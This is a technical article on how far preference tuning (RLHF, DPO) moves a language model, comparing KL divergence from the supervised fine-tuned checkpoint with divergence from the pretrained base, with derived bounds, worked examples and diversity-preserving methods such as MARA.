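# Measuring how far preference tuning moves a language model: divergence from the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint or from the pretrained base

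## The base model, the SFT model and the KL penalty

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text and writes by sampling from those probabilities one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so the same prompt can produce many different responses. Preference tuning shifts these probabilities toward responses that people prefer. Most preference-tuning methods also keep the model close to an earlier version of itself, and researchers often report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two versions as the distance that tuning has moved the model. The earlier version is usually a checkpoint that has already been through one round of fine-tuning. A small divergence therefore means that the model has changed little since that checkpoint, but it may still have changed a lot since pretraining.

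### From pretraining to preference tuning

Developers first train a base model, b, to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The base model continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush and then continued with text about senators, an executive order, gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a model that has been through the later training stages, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

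Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produces most of that change in format. Developers train b further on example responses to get the SFT model, s. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) hired about 40 contractors and assembled about 13,000 training prompts with demonstrations. They made 16 passes over this data because human ratings kept improving, even though loss on held-out examples showed overfitting after the first pass. Training this heavily on a small dataset could plausibly narrow the range of a model's responses before preference tuning begins.

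Preference tuning then turns s into the preference-tuned model, π. In the classic version, labelers compare several responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model on their choices. It outputs a score r(x, y) for response y to prompt x, such that the difference between two scores gives the log odds that a labeler would prefer one response to the other. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), does the rest. Starting as a copy of s, π writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The full objective is to maximize

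E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π‖reference),

where the average runs over prompts and over π's own responses. The reference model is a fixed model, normally s. The penalty strength β sets the exchange rate between reward and divergence, and a larger β holds π closer to the reference. In practice developers subtract β · log[π(y|x) / s(y|x)] from the reward of each sampled response. The objective has an exact solution, the reference reweighted by exp(r/β).

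Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same solution without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged the exact solution so that the reward of a response becomes β times the log-ratio of π to the reference, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in any comparison. For a preferred response y₊ and a rejected response y₋, the loss is

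−log σ( β log[π(y₊|x) / ref(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x) / ref(y₋|x)] ),

where σ is the logistic function. Training widens the gap between the two log-ratios on a fixed set of pairs. It involves no sampling from π and no explicit KL calculation, so anyone who wants to know how far a DPO model has moved must measure it afterwards.

### What the KL divergence measures

For a given prompt, the KL from the SFT model is

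KL(π‖s) = average over responses y from π of [ log π(y|x) − log s(y|x) ].

Researchers then average the KL over prompts. A KL of one nat, the unit when using natural logarithms, means that responses sampled from π are, in the geometric average, about 2.7 times as probable under π as under s. The KL is zero only when the two models give identical probabilities.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. Suppose s splits its probability evenly among four answers and π always gives the first. Then KL(π‖s) is log 4, or 1.39 nats, while KL(s‖π) is infinite, because π never gives three of the answers that s gives. Preference tuning uses KL(π‖reference), which many papers call the reverse KL. In this direction, the penalty for dropping an answer is finite and often modest, but the penalty for giving a response grows without limit as its probability under the reference approaches zero.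 *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) accordingly describes the reverse KL as mode-seeking and the opposite direction as support-covering.

KL also accumulates with response length, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tuned GPT-2 to write 24-token continuations and aimed for a KL of 6 nats on one task and 10 on another, or 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. At those rates, a 500-token answer would have a KL of about 125 or 208 nats. A KL figure is therefore hard to interpret without a response length. The phrase "per-token KL penalty", which Ouyang and colleagues use, can also mislead, because training applies the penalty at each token but the sum over tokens is still the whole-response quantity.

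Nobody can compute the average over all responses exactly, since there are infinitely many possible strings. The standard estimate takes a few steps:

1. Sample responses from π.
2. Run both models over each response and record the log-probability that each assigns to it.
3. Subtract the reference's log-probability from π's, and average the differences.

The reference model generates nothing in this procedure, so answers that it would give but π no longer gives are missing from the sample. Their loss shows up only indirectly, in the higher probability that π assigns to the remaining answers. Replacing s with b in the second step gives the KL from the base model, KL(π‖b), provided that the two models share a token vocabulary.

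The estimate is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative even though the true divergence never is (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025, *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*). A popular alternative adds a correction term that keeps every estimate non-negative, but its variance can be unbounded. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell instead compute the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position of a sampled response and add these up. The variance of this estimate is never higher than that of the simple one.

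Reporting β is a poor substitute for measuring the KL. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, and for some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen KL. The effect of β also depends on how the penalty is implemented. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that an unbiased estimate of the KL need not produce an unbiased gradient. Subtracting the simple log-ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient, but adding it directly to the loss gives a gradient that averages to zero, and so no systematic pull toward the reference at any value of β.

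### Why the reference is usually the SFT model

Developers measure the KL penalty from the SFT model s partly for convenience. They already have the checkpoint, and because training starts from s, the penalty starts at zero and grows only as the policy π moves. The SFT model also follows instructions. If the base model b were the reference, π would be penalized for much of the shift from continuing web text to answering the question, which SFT was meant to bring about.

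A more substantive reason is that a reward model's scores are most trustworthy for responses like those it was trained on, and most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT's reward model came from responses by supervised models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tested what happens farther from the supervised model by training summarization models against one reward model at a range of penalty strengths. Light optimization produced summaries that labelers liked better. With more optimization, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with their judgments. To reduce a similar mismatch in DPO, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a substitute reference model on the preferred responses when the SFT model behind a preference dataset is unavailable.

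Researchers have also defended the penalty on grounds of variety. Both Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues describe it as an entropy bonus, and a line of algebra shows why:

KL(π‖s) = −H(π) − average over π's responses of log s(y|x),

where H(π) is the entropy of π, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are. Shrinking the KL thus favors higher entropy, but it also favors responses that s already finds likely. Rafailov and colleagues add that the constraint maintains the diversity of generations and prevents collapse onto single high-reward answers. These are reasonable arguments about keeping the variety that s has. They do not address variety that SFT has already removed.

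### How this became standard

Penalizing divergence from a trained model predates large language models. *Sequence Tutor* (2016) framed sequence generation as maximizing a reward while staying close to a model trained on data by maximum likelihood. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) applied the approach to dialogue, penalizing divergence from a pretrained model.

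Ziegler and colleagues adopted the KL penalty the same year, with a reference model that depended on the task. For summarization, they used a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 with no supervised training on summaries. For the style tasks, which covered sentiment and descriptiveness, they first fine-tuned GPT-2 on BookCorpus, a collection of books. In every experiment they also lowered the initial model's sampling temperature, to 0.5 for news summaries and 0.7 for Reddit posts and the style tasks. This concentrates probability on likelier tokens, so even the summarization reference had a somewhat narrower distribution than the pretrained GPT-2.

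The SFT model became the reference for the KL penalty in 2020, when Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on human-written summaries of Reddit posts, started reinforcement learning from them, and penalized KL from the same supervised models. The reference changed because reinforcement learning now started from a different model. The rule for choosing it hardly changed, since the 2019 reference was also the model from which reinforcement learning began.

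In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues extended the same arrangement from summarization to general instructions with InstructGPT. In the main version of the model, they kept one link to pretraining by adding a term that rewards π for assigning high probability to pretraining text, because preference tuning had lowered scores on several public benchmarks. This term preserves the model's ability to predict documents, but it does not penalize divergence from b in responses to users' prompts.

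Cha and Cho wrote in 2025 that practitioners almost always regularize toward the initial SFT model, and they criticized researchers for studying how to regularize while neglecting which model to regularize toward. Practice in 2026 is similar. Lambert calls the KL penalty the most popular form of regularization in preference tuning and says the reference is most commonly the instruction-tuned model and occasionally an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint. Some stages of modern pipelines have no KL penalty. For example, Olmo 3, an open model family studied in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), goes through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

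### Measuring spread

KL divergence compares two models. Measuring how varied one model's responses to a single prompt are requires other metrics, and different metrics capture different kinds of variety.

Entropy, −Σ p(y) log p(y), measures uncertainty over responses. Its exponential is the effective number of answers, which is 8 for a model that divides its probability evenly among eight answers and lower if the division is uneven. This number becomes extremely large for long responses, so Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, divide the entropy by the length of the response before taking the exponential. The result, which they call the branching factor, is the effective number of next tokens available at an average step.

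These two metrics treat a rewording as a different response. Other metrics are meant to compare meanings, and they require only sampled text, not the model's probabilities. They use an embedding model, which converts each response into a vector so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Sentence-embedding distance is the average cosine distance between pairs of responses to the same prompt. It is close to 0 when the responses all mean the same thing and close to 1 when they are unrelated. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) adapts measures of biodiversity to calculate an effective number of dissimilar responses. The score is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues of K/n, where K is the matrix of similarities between all n responses. It is 1 when the responses are identical and n when they are completely dissimilar.

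The choice between average distance and the Vendi score affects how large a loss appears. Friedman and Dieng show that average distance becomes less sensitive as variety grows. In a large sample split equally among eight wholly unrelated kinds of answer, the average distance is about 0.875 and the Vendi score is 8. With four kinds, the figures are 0.75 and 4, so the same change is a 14% loss in average distance and a 50% loss in Vendi score. Sampling settings also affect the results. Yang and colleagues sample at temperature 1.0 in their main experiments and Karouzos and colleagues at 0.6, so their absolute numbers are not directly comparable.

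### Two meanings of "base model"

Papers differ in which checkpoint they call the "base model". Yang and colleagues use the term for a model without instruction tuning or preference tuning, and Karouzos and colleagues also use it for the pretrained model. But Shah and colleagues use the "initial base model" as the reference in all their experiments, and one of those models is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned. Rafailov and colleagues call the SFT model the "base reference policy". A plot labeled "KL from the base model" may therefore show divergence from whichever checkpoint training started from. Here the base model is always b, the model after pretraining and before any instruction or preference training.

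The formula for KL(π‖s) does not include the pretrained model b. A value of a few nats per response means that π is close to the SFT model s, however far SFT had already moved s from b. This leaves open how much of the pretrained model's spread survives in π.

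## What closeness to the SFT model implies about distance from the base model

How far the preference-tuned model π is from the base model b depends on how far SFT moved the model from b and how far preference tuning then moved it from the SFT model s. Researchers with access to all three models can separate the two contributions exactly. If they know only KL(π‖s) and how s compares with b, they can still bound KL(π‖b), but the bounds become very wide for long responses.

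### Splitting the KL from the base model

Fix a prompt and write E_π for the average over responses sampled from π. Take the definition of the KL from the base model, add and subtract log s, and regroup:

KL(π‖b) = E_π[ log π − log b ]

= E_π[ log π − log s + log s − log b ]

= E_π[ log π − log s ] + E_π[ log s − log b ]

= KL(π‖s) + E_π[ log(s/b) ].

This is exact and requires only that s and b give non-zero probability to everything π generates, which is true of ordinary language models sampled without truncation. It holds for each prompt, so it also holds for the average over prompts.

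For a single response, log(s/b) measures how much more or less likely SFT made it. E_π[log(s/b)] averages this log-ratio over π's responses, while KL(s‖b) averages it over the SFT model's responses. The two averages are equal when π equals s and usually differ as π moves away from s. If preference tuning favors responses that SFT had made more likely, E_π[log(s/b)] is larger than KL(s‖b). If it favors responses that SFT had made less likely, E_π[log(s/b)] is smaller and can even be negative, which would put π closer to b than to s.

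### An example with eight answers

Suppose a prompt has eight possible answers, all equally likely under the base model. SFT shifts most of the probability to one answer, and preference tuning shifts a little more to it.

| | Base model b | SFT model s | Preference-tuned model π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first answer | 0.125 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Probability of the second answer | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
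| Probability of each of the other six | 0.125 | 0.1/6 ≈ 0.0167 | 0.05/6 ≈ 0.0083 |
| Entropy (nats) | 2.079 | 0.981 | 0.702 |
| Effective number of answers | 8 | 2.67 | 2.02 |
| KL from the SFT model (nats) | 1.237 | 0 | 0.029 |
| KL from the base model (nats) | 0 | 1.098 | 1.377 |

The log-ratio log(s/b) is 1.723 for the first answer, 0.470 for the second and −2.015 for each of the rest. Weighting these by the SFT model's probabilities gives KL(s‖b):

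0.7 × 1.723 + 0.2 × 0.470 − 0.1 × 2.015 = 1.098.

Weighting them by π's probabilities gives the shift on π's responses:

0.8 × 1.723 + 0.15 × 0.470 − 0.05 × 2.015 = 1.348.

Adding KL(π‖s) = 0.029 to the second figure gives KL(π‖b) = 1.377.

KL(π‖s) is only 0.029 nats, so by that measure preference tuning hardly changed the model. The tuned model's KL from the base model is 47 times larger, and its effective number of answers is about 2, down from 8 in the base model. SFT accounts for 1.098 of the 1.377 nats of lost entropy, or 80%. Preference tuning removed the other 0.279 nats, which shows that entropy can fall sharply at small KL even from one fixed reference.

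### Why the two distances do not add up

KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, as *Complexity of Non-Log-Concave Sampling in Fisher Information* (2026) notes, so KL(π‖b) can be larger than KL(π‖s) + KL(s‖b). In the eight-answer example, KL(π‖b) is 1.377 nats, while the sum is 1.127 nats.

The discrepancy can be far larger. Suppose SFT trains the model to write a 500-token form letter, which s produces in one response out of a thousand. Suppose also that log(s/b) for this letter is 1,000, or 2 nats per token, and that s otherwise behaves like b. Then KL(s‖b) is only about 1 nat, because the letter is so rare. If preference tuning then raises the letter's frequency to one response in ten, KL(π‖s) is only 0.37 nats, but KL(π‖b) is about 100 nats.

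*On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (2021) proves a relaxed triangle inequality for Gaussians, with a bound that depends only on the sizes of the two steps. The form-letter example shows that no such bound holds for language models in general.

The distances can also add up to a lower bound. If s is the member closest to b in a convex set of distributions (one that contains every mixture of its members), the Pythagorean inequality gives KL(π‖b) ≥ KL(π‖s) + KL(s‖b) for every π in the set. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) extends this inequality to a wider family of divergences. But Lambert shows that minimizing the usual SFT loss is equivalent to minimizing the KL from the distribution of example responses to the model. The base model is where this training starts and does not appear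 in the loss, so SFT need not find the model closest to b. The sum may still be a valid lower bound, as it is in the eight-answer example, but SFT does not guarantee it.

### Bounds that hold for any three models

Bounds that always hold need a different measure of the gap between s and b. A Rényi divergence has an adjustable order, α, which determines how heavily it weights extreme probability ratios. KL takes the logarithm of each ratio and then averages. A Rényi divergence raises each ratio to a power, averages the results and takes the logarithm last:

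D_α(s‖b) = 1/(α − 1) · log E_s[ (s/b)^(α−1) ].

As α approaches 1, this becomes KL(s‖b). Van Erven and Harremoës prove that it never decreases as α rises, so D_½(s‖b) ≤ KL(s‖b) ≤ D_2(s‖b). Written as sums over responses, the two outer quantities are

D_½(s‖b) = −2 log Σ √(s·b)

D_2(s‖b) = log Σ s²/b.

D_½ is small whenever the two models put appreciable probability on the same responses, even if most of their probability is on different ones. Responses that SFT made enormously more likely make D_2 large, even if s rarely gives them.

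The other ingredient is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which limits how much the average of a function f can rise when responses come from π instead of s. Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2024), in *Sibson α-Mutual Information and its Variational Representations*, give it as a formula for the KL divergence, from which it follows that

E_π[f] ≤ KL(π‖s) + log E_s[e^f].

For the upper bound, choose f = log(s/b). Then e^f is s/b, and the logarithm of its average over the SFT model's responses is D_2(s‖b). The inequality becomes

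E_π[ log(s/b) ] ≤ KL(π‖s) + D_2(s‖b).

Adding KL(π‖s) to both sides turns the left-hand side into KL(π‖b), by the identity above:

KL(π‖b) ≤ 2·KL(π‖s) + D_2(s‖b).

*Shifted Composition III* (2024) takes another route to a bound of this type, as the limit of a weak triangle inequality for Rényi divergences.

For the lower bound, choose f = ½ log(b/s). The average of e^f over the SFT model's responses is now Σ √(s·b), whose logarithm is −½·D_½(s‖b). So

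½·E_π[ log(b/s) ] ≤ KL(π‖s) − ½·D_½(s‖b).

Multiplying by −2 reverses the inequality:

E_π[ log(s/b) ] ≥ D_½(s‖b) − 2·KL(π‖s).

Adding KL(π‖s) again gives

KL(π‖b) ≥ D_½(s‖b) − KL(π‖s).

Without the factor of ½, f would be log(b/s), so the average of e^f would be 1 and its logarithm would be 0. We would then learn only that KL(π‖b) is at least zero, which is always true.

If the SFT model is far from the base, a policy very close to the SFT model must also be far from the base. Here "far" refers to D_½(s‖b), which may be much smaller than KL(s‖b), and "very close" means that KL(π‖s) is well below D_½(s‖b).

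In the eight-answer example, D_½(s‖b) is 0.636 and D_2(s‖b) is 1.448. The bounds therefore place KL(π‖b) between 0.61 and 1.51 nats, and the true value is 1.377. The only quantity computed from π that the bounds use is its KL from the SFT model, and they imply that π is at least 20 times farther from b than from s.

An identity in van Erven and Harremoës's paper shows what the bounds leave out. The lower bound is exact only if π is proportional to √(s·b), halfway back from s to b on a logarithmic scale. The upper bound is exact only if π is proportional to s²/b, which amounts to applying SFT's reweighting a second time. Other orders give similar bounds and can be tighter:

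KL(π‖b) ≥ D_α(s‖b) − α/(1 − α) · KL(π‖s), for α between 0 and 1

KL(π‖b) ≤ D_α(s‖b) + α/(α − 1) · KL(π‖s), for α above 1.

An order of 0.8 raises the lower bound in the example to 0.83. An order of 1.25 lowers the upper bound to 1.38, almost exactly the true value, because π is nearly the SFT model's distribution with each probability raised to the power 1.25 and the results rescaled. For a more typical policy, the upper bound would not be so close to the true value.

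### Why the bounds are loose for long responses

Rényi divergences add up over independent parts of a response. If a response answers 100 independent copies of the eight-answer question, KL(π‖s) is 2.9 nats and KL(π‖b) is 138 nats, but the bounds on KL(π‖b) are 61 and 151 nats. The gap between the bounds is 90 nats, compared with 0.9 nats for a single question.

Bounds are harder to derive for real text, because tokens depend on one another and a rare type of response can dominate D_½ or D_2. Suppose SFT gives the model a new style, except that in one response out of a thousand it still writes exactly as the base model would. D_½(s‖b) then cannot exceed log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, however long the responses are, while KL(s‖b) could be in the hundreds. The lower bound is weak here because preference tuning really could pick out the one-in-a-thousand behavior and return all the way to b, while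 staying within 6.9 nats of KL from the SFT model.

D_2 has the opposite weakness. In the form-letter example, KL(s‖b) is only about 1 nat, but D_2 is about 993 nats because a single rare response has a very large probability ratio. This also makes D_2 hard to estimate. A researcher who sampled 200 responses from s would probably never see the letter and would conclude that the two models were almost identical.

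KL(π‖s) is often not as small as these bounds require. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports a divergence of about 0.082 nats per token between a DPO-trained model and its reference, averaged over eight training runs, and describes this as mild drift. At that rate, a 500-token response would have a KL of 41 nats, and the lower bound would be informative only if D_½(s‖b) exceeded 41 nats. This conversion is rough because the 0.082 figure comes from prewritten answers to an extraction task, not from responses the tuned model sampled.

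For long responses, then, the bounds are mainly useful for showing what is possible in principle. Anyone with access to b can get a better estimate by sampling responses from π, scoring them under all three models, and applying the identity.

### Divergence from the base model and lost entropy

In the eight-answer example, KL(π‖b) is exactly the entropy that π has lost relative to b: 2.079 − 0.702 = 1.377. This is a special property of the uniform base model. To see why, split KL(π‖b) into cross-entropy and entropy, as with KL(π‖s) earlier:

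KL(π‖b) = −E_π[ log b ] − H(π).

The cross-entropy, −E_π[log b], measures how improbable π's responses are under the base model. Subtracting the lost entropy, H(b) − H(π), from both sides gives

KL(π‖b) − [ H(b) − H(π) ] = −E_π[ log b ] − H(b).

The right-hand side is zero when π's responses have the same average log probability under b as the base model's own responses. If b is uniform over eight answers, every answer has log b = −log 8, so the condition holds for every π. If b is not uniform, the condition holds only for some choices of π.

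A base model that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time shows how far apart the two quantities can be:

| Preference-tuned model's probabilities | KL from the base model (nats) | Entropy lost (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% and 1% | 0.071 | 0.269 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.511 | −0.368 (a gain) |
| 10% and 90% | 1.758 | 0 |

The model with the smallest KL from the base has lost the most entropy, while the model that swaps the two probabilities has the largest KL and unchanged entropy. The first model is an example of what *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) calls distribution sharpening, in which likely responses become likelier and unlikely ones rarer. Sharpening moves π toward responses that already had high probability under b, so the cross-entropy falls below H(b) and KL(π‖b) is smaller than the lost entropy.

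*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) splits the training penalty in the same way. Its method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the two terms separate weights, but neither term involves b when the reference is s.

### What a small KL from the SFT model does limit

A small KL(π‖s) limits what preference tuning can have changed. *TMS* (2026) uses Pinsker's inequality to bound the change in any score between 0 and 1 when a model moves away from its starting policy. In its standard form, with s as the starting policy, the inequality limits the change in average score to √(KL(π‖s)/2). The score could be accuracy on a test or whether the response is of a certain type. In the eight-answer example, the limit is 0.12, and the largest actual change in the probability of any set of answers is 0.10. With a limit of 0.12, preference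 tuning cannot have removed a type of answer that s gives 20% of the time. The limit reaches 1 at 2 nats, so the inequality rules out no change in score for a long response with a KL of 41 nats.

A similar limit applies to reward gains. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that with s as the reference, the average reward can rise by at most √(2σ²·KL(π‖s)) if the rewards of s's responses have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ². Both limits apply to the change from s to π and do not depend on b.

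Best-of-n sampling generates n responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Mroueh proves, under fairly mild assumptions, that the resulting policy's KL from the original model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 1.84 for n = 16. When the original model is an SFT model, this limit is the same however much of the base model's variety it kept.

KL(π‖s) therefore bounds what preference tuning added but gives no information about what SFT removed. If s and π stay as they are in the eight-answer example, KL(π‖s) is 0.029 nats whatever the base model is, but KL(π‖b) varies. If SFT had done nothing, so that b equaled s, KL(π‖b) would also be 0.029 nats. With the uniform base over eight answers, it is 1.377 nats. If the base had instead spread its probability evenly over 1,000 answers, including these eight, it would be 6.205 nats, and the effective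 number of answers would have fallen from 1,000 to about 2.

The remedy is to measure every model from the same starting point. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) does this within fine-tuning, comparing each updated model with a fixed reference instead of with the previous training step. For questions about the pretrained model's spread, the reference has to be b.

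## What preference tuning inherits from a narrowed reference

The choice of reference affects training as well as measurement. If SFT has already concentrated the model's probability on a few answers, the optimum of the usual penalized objective is also biased toward those answers, and lowering the penalty strength β does not remove that bias.

### The optimum of the penalized objective

Fix a prompt and write ref for the reference model. The objective is

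J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − β Σ π(y)·log[ π(y)/ref(y) ]

= −β Σ π(y)·[ log π(y) − log ref(y) − r(y)/β ].

The last two terms in the brackets combine into the logarithm of ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β). These products do not generally sum to 1, but dividing them by their total, Z, gives a probability distribution:

π*(y) = ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting π* back into the objective gives

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

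Z does not depend on π, and the KL term is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats this kind of training as approximate Bayesian updating, with the reference as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = ref(y₁)/ref(y₂) · exp( [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β ).

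When two answers have the same reward, the exponential is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under the reference for any β. Similarly, in Bayesian inference, evidence that is equally likely under two hypotheses doesn't change their prior odds. In the eight-answer example, the SFT model gives its top answer 70% of the time and each rare answer 1.67% of the time, a ratio of 42 to 1. If the reward model scores the top answer and a rare one equally, the optimal policy keeps that ratio whether β is 10 or 0.001. No value of β restores the base model's ratio of 1 to 1.

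Lowering β does remove answers with lower rewards. Suppose the second answer is wrong and the other seven are equally good. As β approaches zero, the wrong answer loses all its probability to the seven good ones, in proportion to their probabilities under s. The top answer then has 87.5% of the probability, and the effective number of answers is 1.8. With b as the reference and the same reward, the effective number would be 7.

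### The SFT reference as an added reward

The identity KL(π‖b) = KL(π‖s) + E_π[log(s/b)] allows us to rewrite the objective with b as the reference. Multiply it by β, solve for the penalty, and substitute:

E_π[ r ] − β·KL(π‖s) = E_π[ r + β·log(s/b) ] − β·KL(π‖b).

The two sides are equal for every π, not only at the optimum, so penalizing divergence from the SFT model is the same as penalizing divergence from the base model and adding β·log(s/b) to the reward.

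At β = 0.05, the added reward in the example is 0.086 for the top answer and −0.101 for a rare one, so the rare answer needs about 0.19 more reward from the reward model to match the top one. Reward differences are log odds of preference, so this gap corresponds to labelers choosing the rare answer in 55% of comparisons. A rare answer that people clearly prefer can easily make up the difference, but when they are nearly indifferent, the added reward determines which answer has the higher total.

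Both answers also stay common only if the difference in their rewards falls within a fairly narrow range. For neither to be more than twice as likely as the other, the rare answer's reward must be higher by between 0.15 and 0.22. With b as the reference, the range would be equally wide but centered on zero. A broad reference thus removes the bias toward the SFT model's most likely answer, but small differences in reward can still produce a narrow policy.

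The added reward can be large for long responses, because log(s/b) sums over tokens. If log(s/b) is 40 nats higher for one response than for another, its added reward is 2 units higher at β = 0.05. Labelers would have to prefer the other response 88% of the time to offset this.

### Why developers might want the added reward

Because log(s/b) is higher for responses that SFT made more likely, the added term in effect rewards resemblance to the demonstrations. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) supports this reading, observing that any fine-tuned model maximizes a reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, where the reward is the scaled log-ratio of the two models. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024) combines an SFT reward of this kind with an alignment reward to go directly from the base model to the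 aligned model.

There is some evidence that such log-ratios contain useful information about quality. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Beyond Imitation* that SFT is a special case of a method for inferring rewards from expert behavior. They recovered a reward for each token by comparing the SFT model with a baseline, then trained on that reward with reinforcement learning. The resulting models consistently beat the SFT models on instruction-following benchmarks.

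The added SFT term can also make up for gaps in the reward model by penalizing a response that continues the prompt as if it were a web page, which the reward model may never have learned to do. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) argues that dropping the penalty is often unwise because unconstrained optimization tends to produce incoherent text. It adds that a fixed reference also limits how the policy can change. However, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, conclude that a KL penalty does not mitigate reward errors when those errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are relatively common.

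The log-ratio log(s/b) rewards everything SFT made more likely, including accidents of the dataset. If a prompt has eight good answers and the dataset contains only one of them, SFT can make that answer more likely than the other seven without any evidence that it is better. The useful part of SFT may come early. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) ran DPO from SFT checkpoints saved at different steps and concluded that SFT had brought the implicit reward into a reasonable range by step 150. Scores on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, followed a very similar curve. If this holds more widely, developers could keep much of the benefit with a shorter SFT stage that perhaps narrows the model less.

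### Changing the target distribution

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that variety depends on whether the target distribution has many peaks. The reward, the reference, the type of penalty and β jointly determine that target, and a language model is flexible enough to match a target with many peaks under either the reverse KL or the forward KL, KL(ref‖π). They therefore disagree with the common explanation that variety is lost because the reverse KL is mode-seeking, and that switching to the forward KL should help. The mode-seeking intuition comes from fitting a simple distribution, such as a single Gaussian, to a complicated one.

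Common settings produce a target concentrated on one region. With β = 0.001 and two answers equally likely under the reference, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. When two answers have equal rewards, as correct answers do in mathematics tasks that score each of them 1, the target keeps the reference's ratio between them. The forward KL also keeps this ratio, since its optimum is β·ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)) for a constant Λ.

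*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that KL regularization prevents mode collapse. Its proof correctly shows that every answer with non-zero probability under the reference keeps a non-zero probability at the optimum, but that probability could be 10⁻⁴³, which is too low for any user to ever see the answer.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, two answers are equally likely in the target if

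r(y₂) − r(y₁) = β·[ log ref(y₁) − log ref(y₂) ].

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with 100 possible outputs and two high-reward regions. One region had a reward of 0.75, and the other had a reward of 1 but a lower reference probability. The formula predicted that the policy's preference would switch at β ≈ 0.132, and in training the switch occurred between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

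Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), adjusts the rewards so that this condition holds for all good responses:

1. Set a reward threshold above which a response counts as good.
2. In each training batch, find the good response with the highest reference probability and call it the anchor, z.
3. Replace the reward of every good response y with r(z) + β·[log ref(z) − log ref(y)].

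In the formula for π*, the new term cancels ref(y), so all good responses have the same probability. Responses below the threshold keep their original rewards. In the eight-answer example at β = 0.05, a rare answer that is as good as the top one receives the missing 0.19 in reward, and the ratio of their probabilities becomes 1 to 1.

MARA can therefore recover spread that the reference has lost, without using b. But the policy has to sample an answer before MARA can raise its reward. It can easily sample an answer that s gives 1.67% of the time, but is very unlikely to sample one that s gives once in a million responses. The target is also uniform over good responses rather than matching the base model's distribution. For long text, it is uniform over strings, so an answer that can be worded in more ways gets more probability.

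In the first language-model experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with ordinary KL penalties collapsed to a single number. Most collapsed to 1, which the starting model already produced more often. Many of the MARA runs produced the two numbers almost equally often.

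The second experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts against a reward model. The evaluation used a separate reward model and ten responses to each prompt from a novelty benchmark:

| Model | Held-out reward | Distinct n-grams | Sentence-embedding distance | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
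| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

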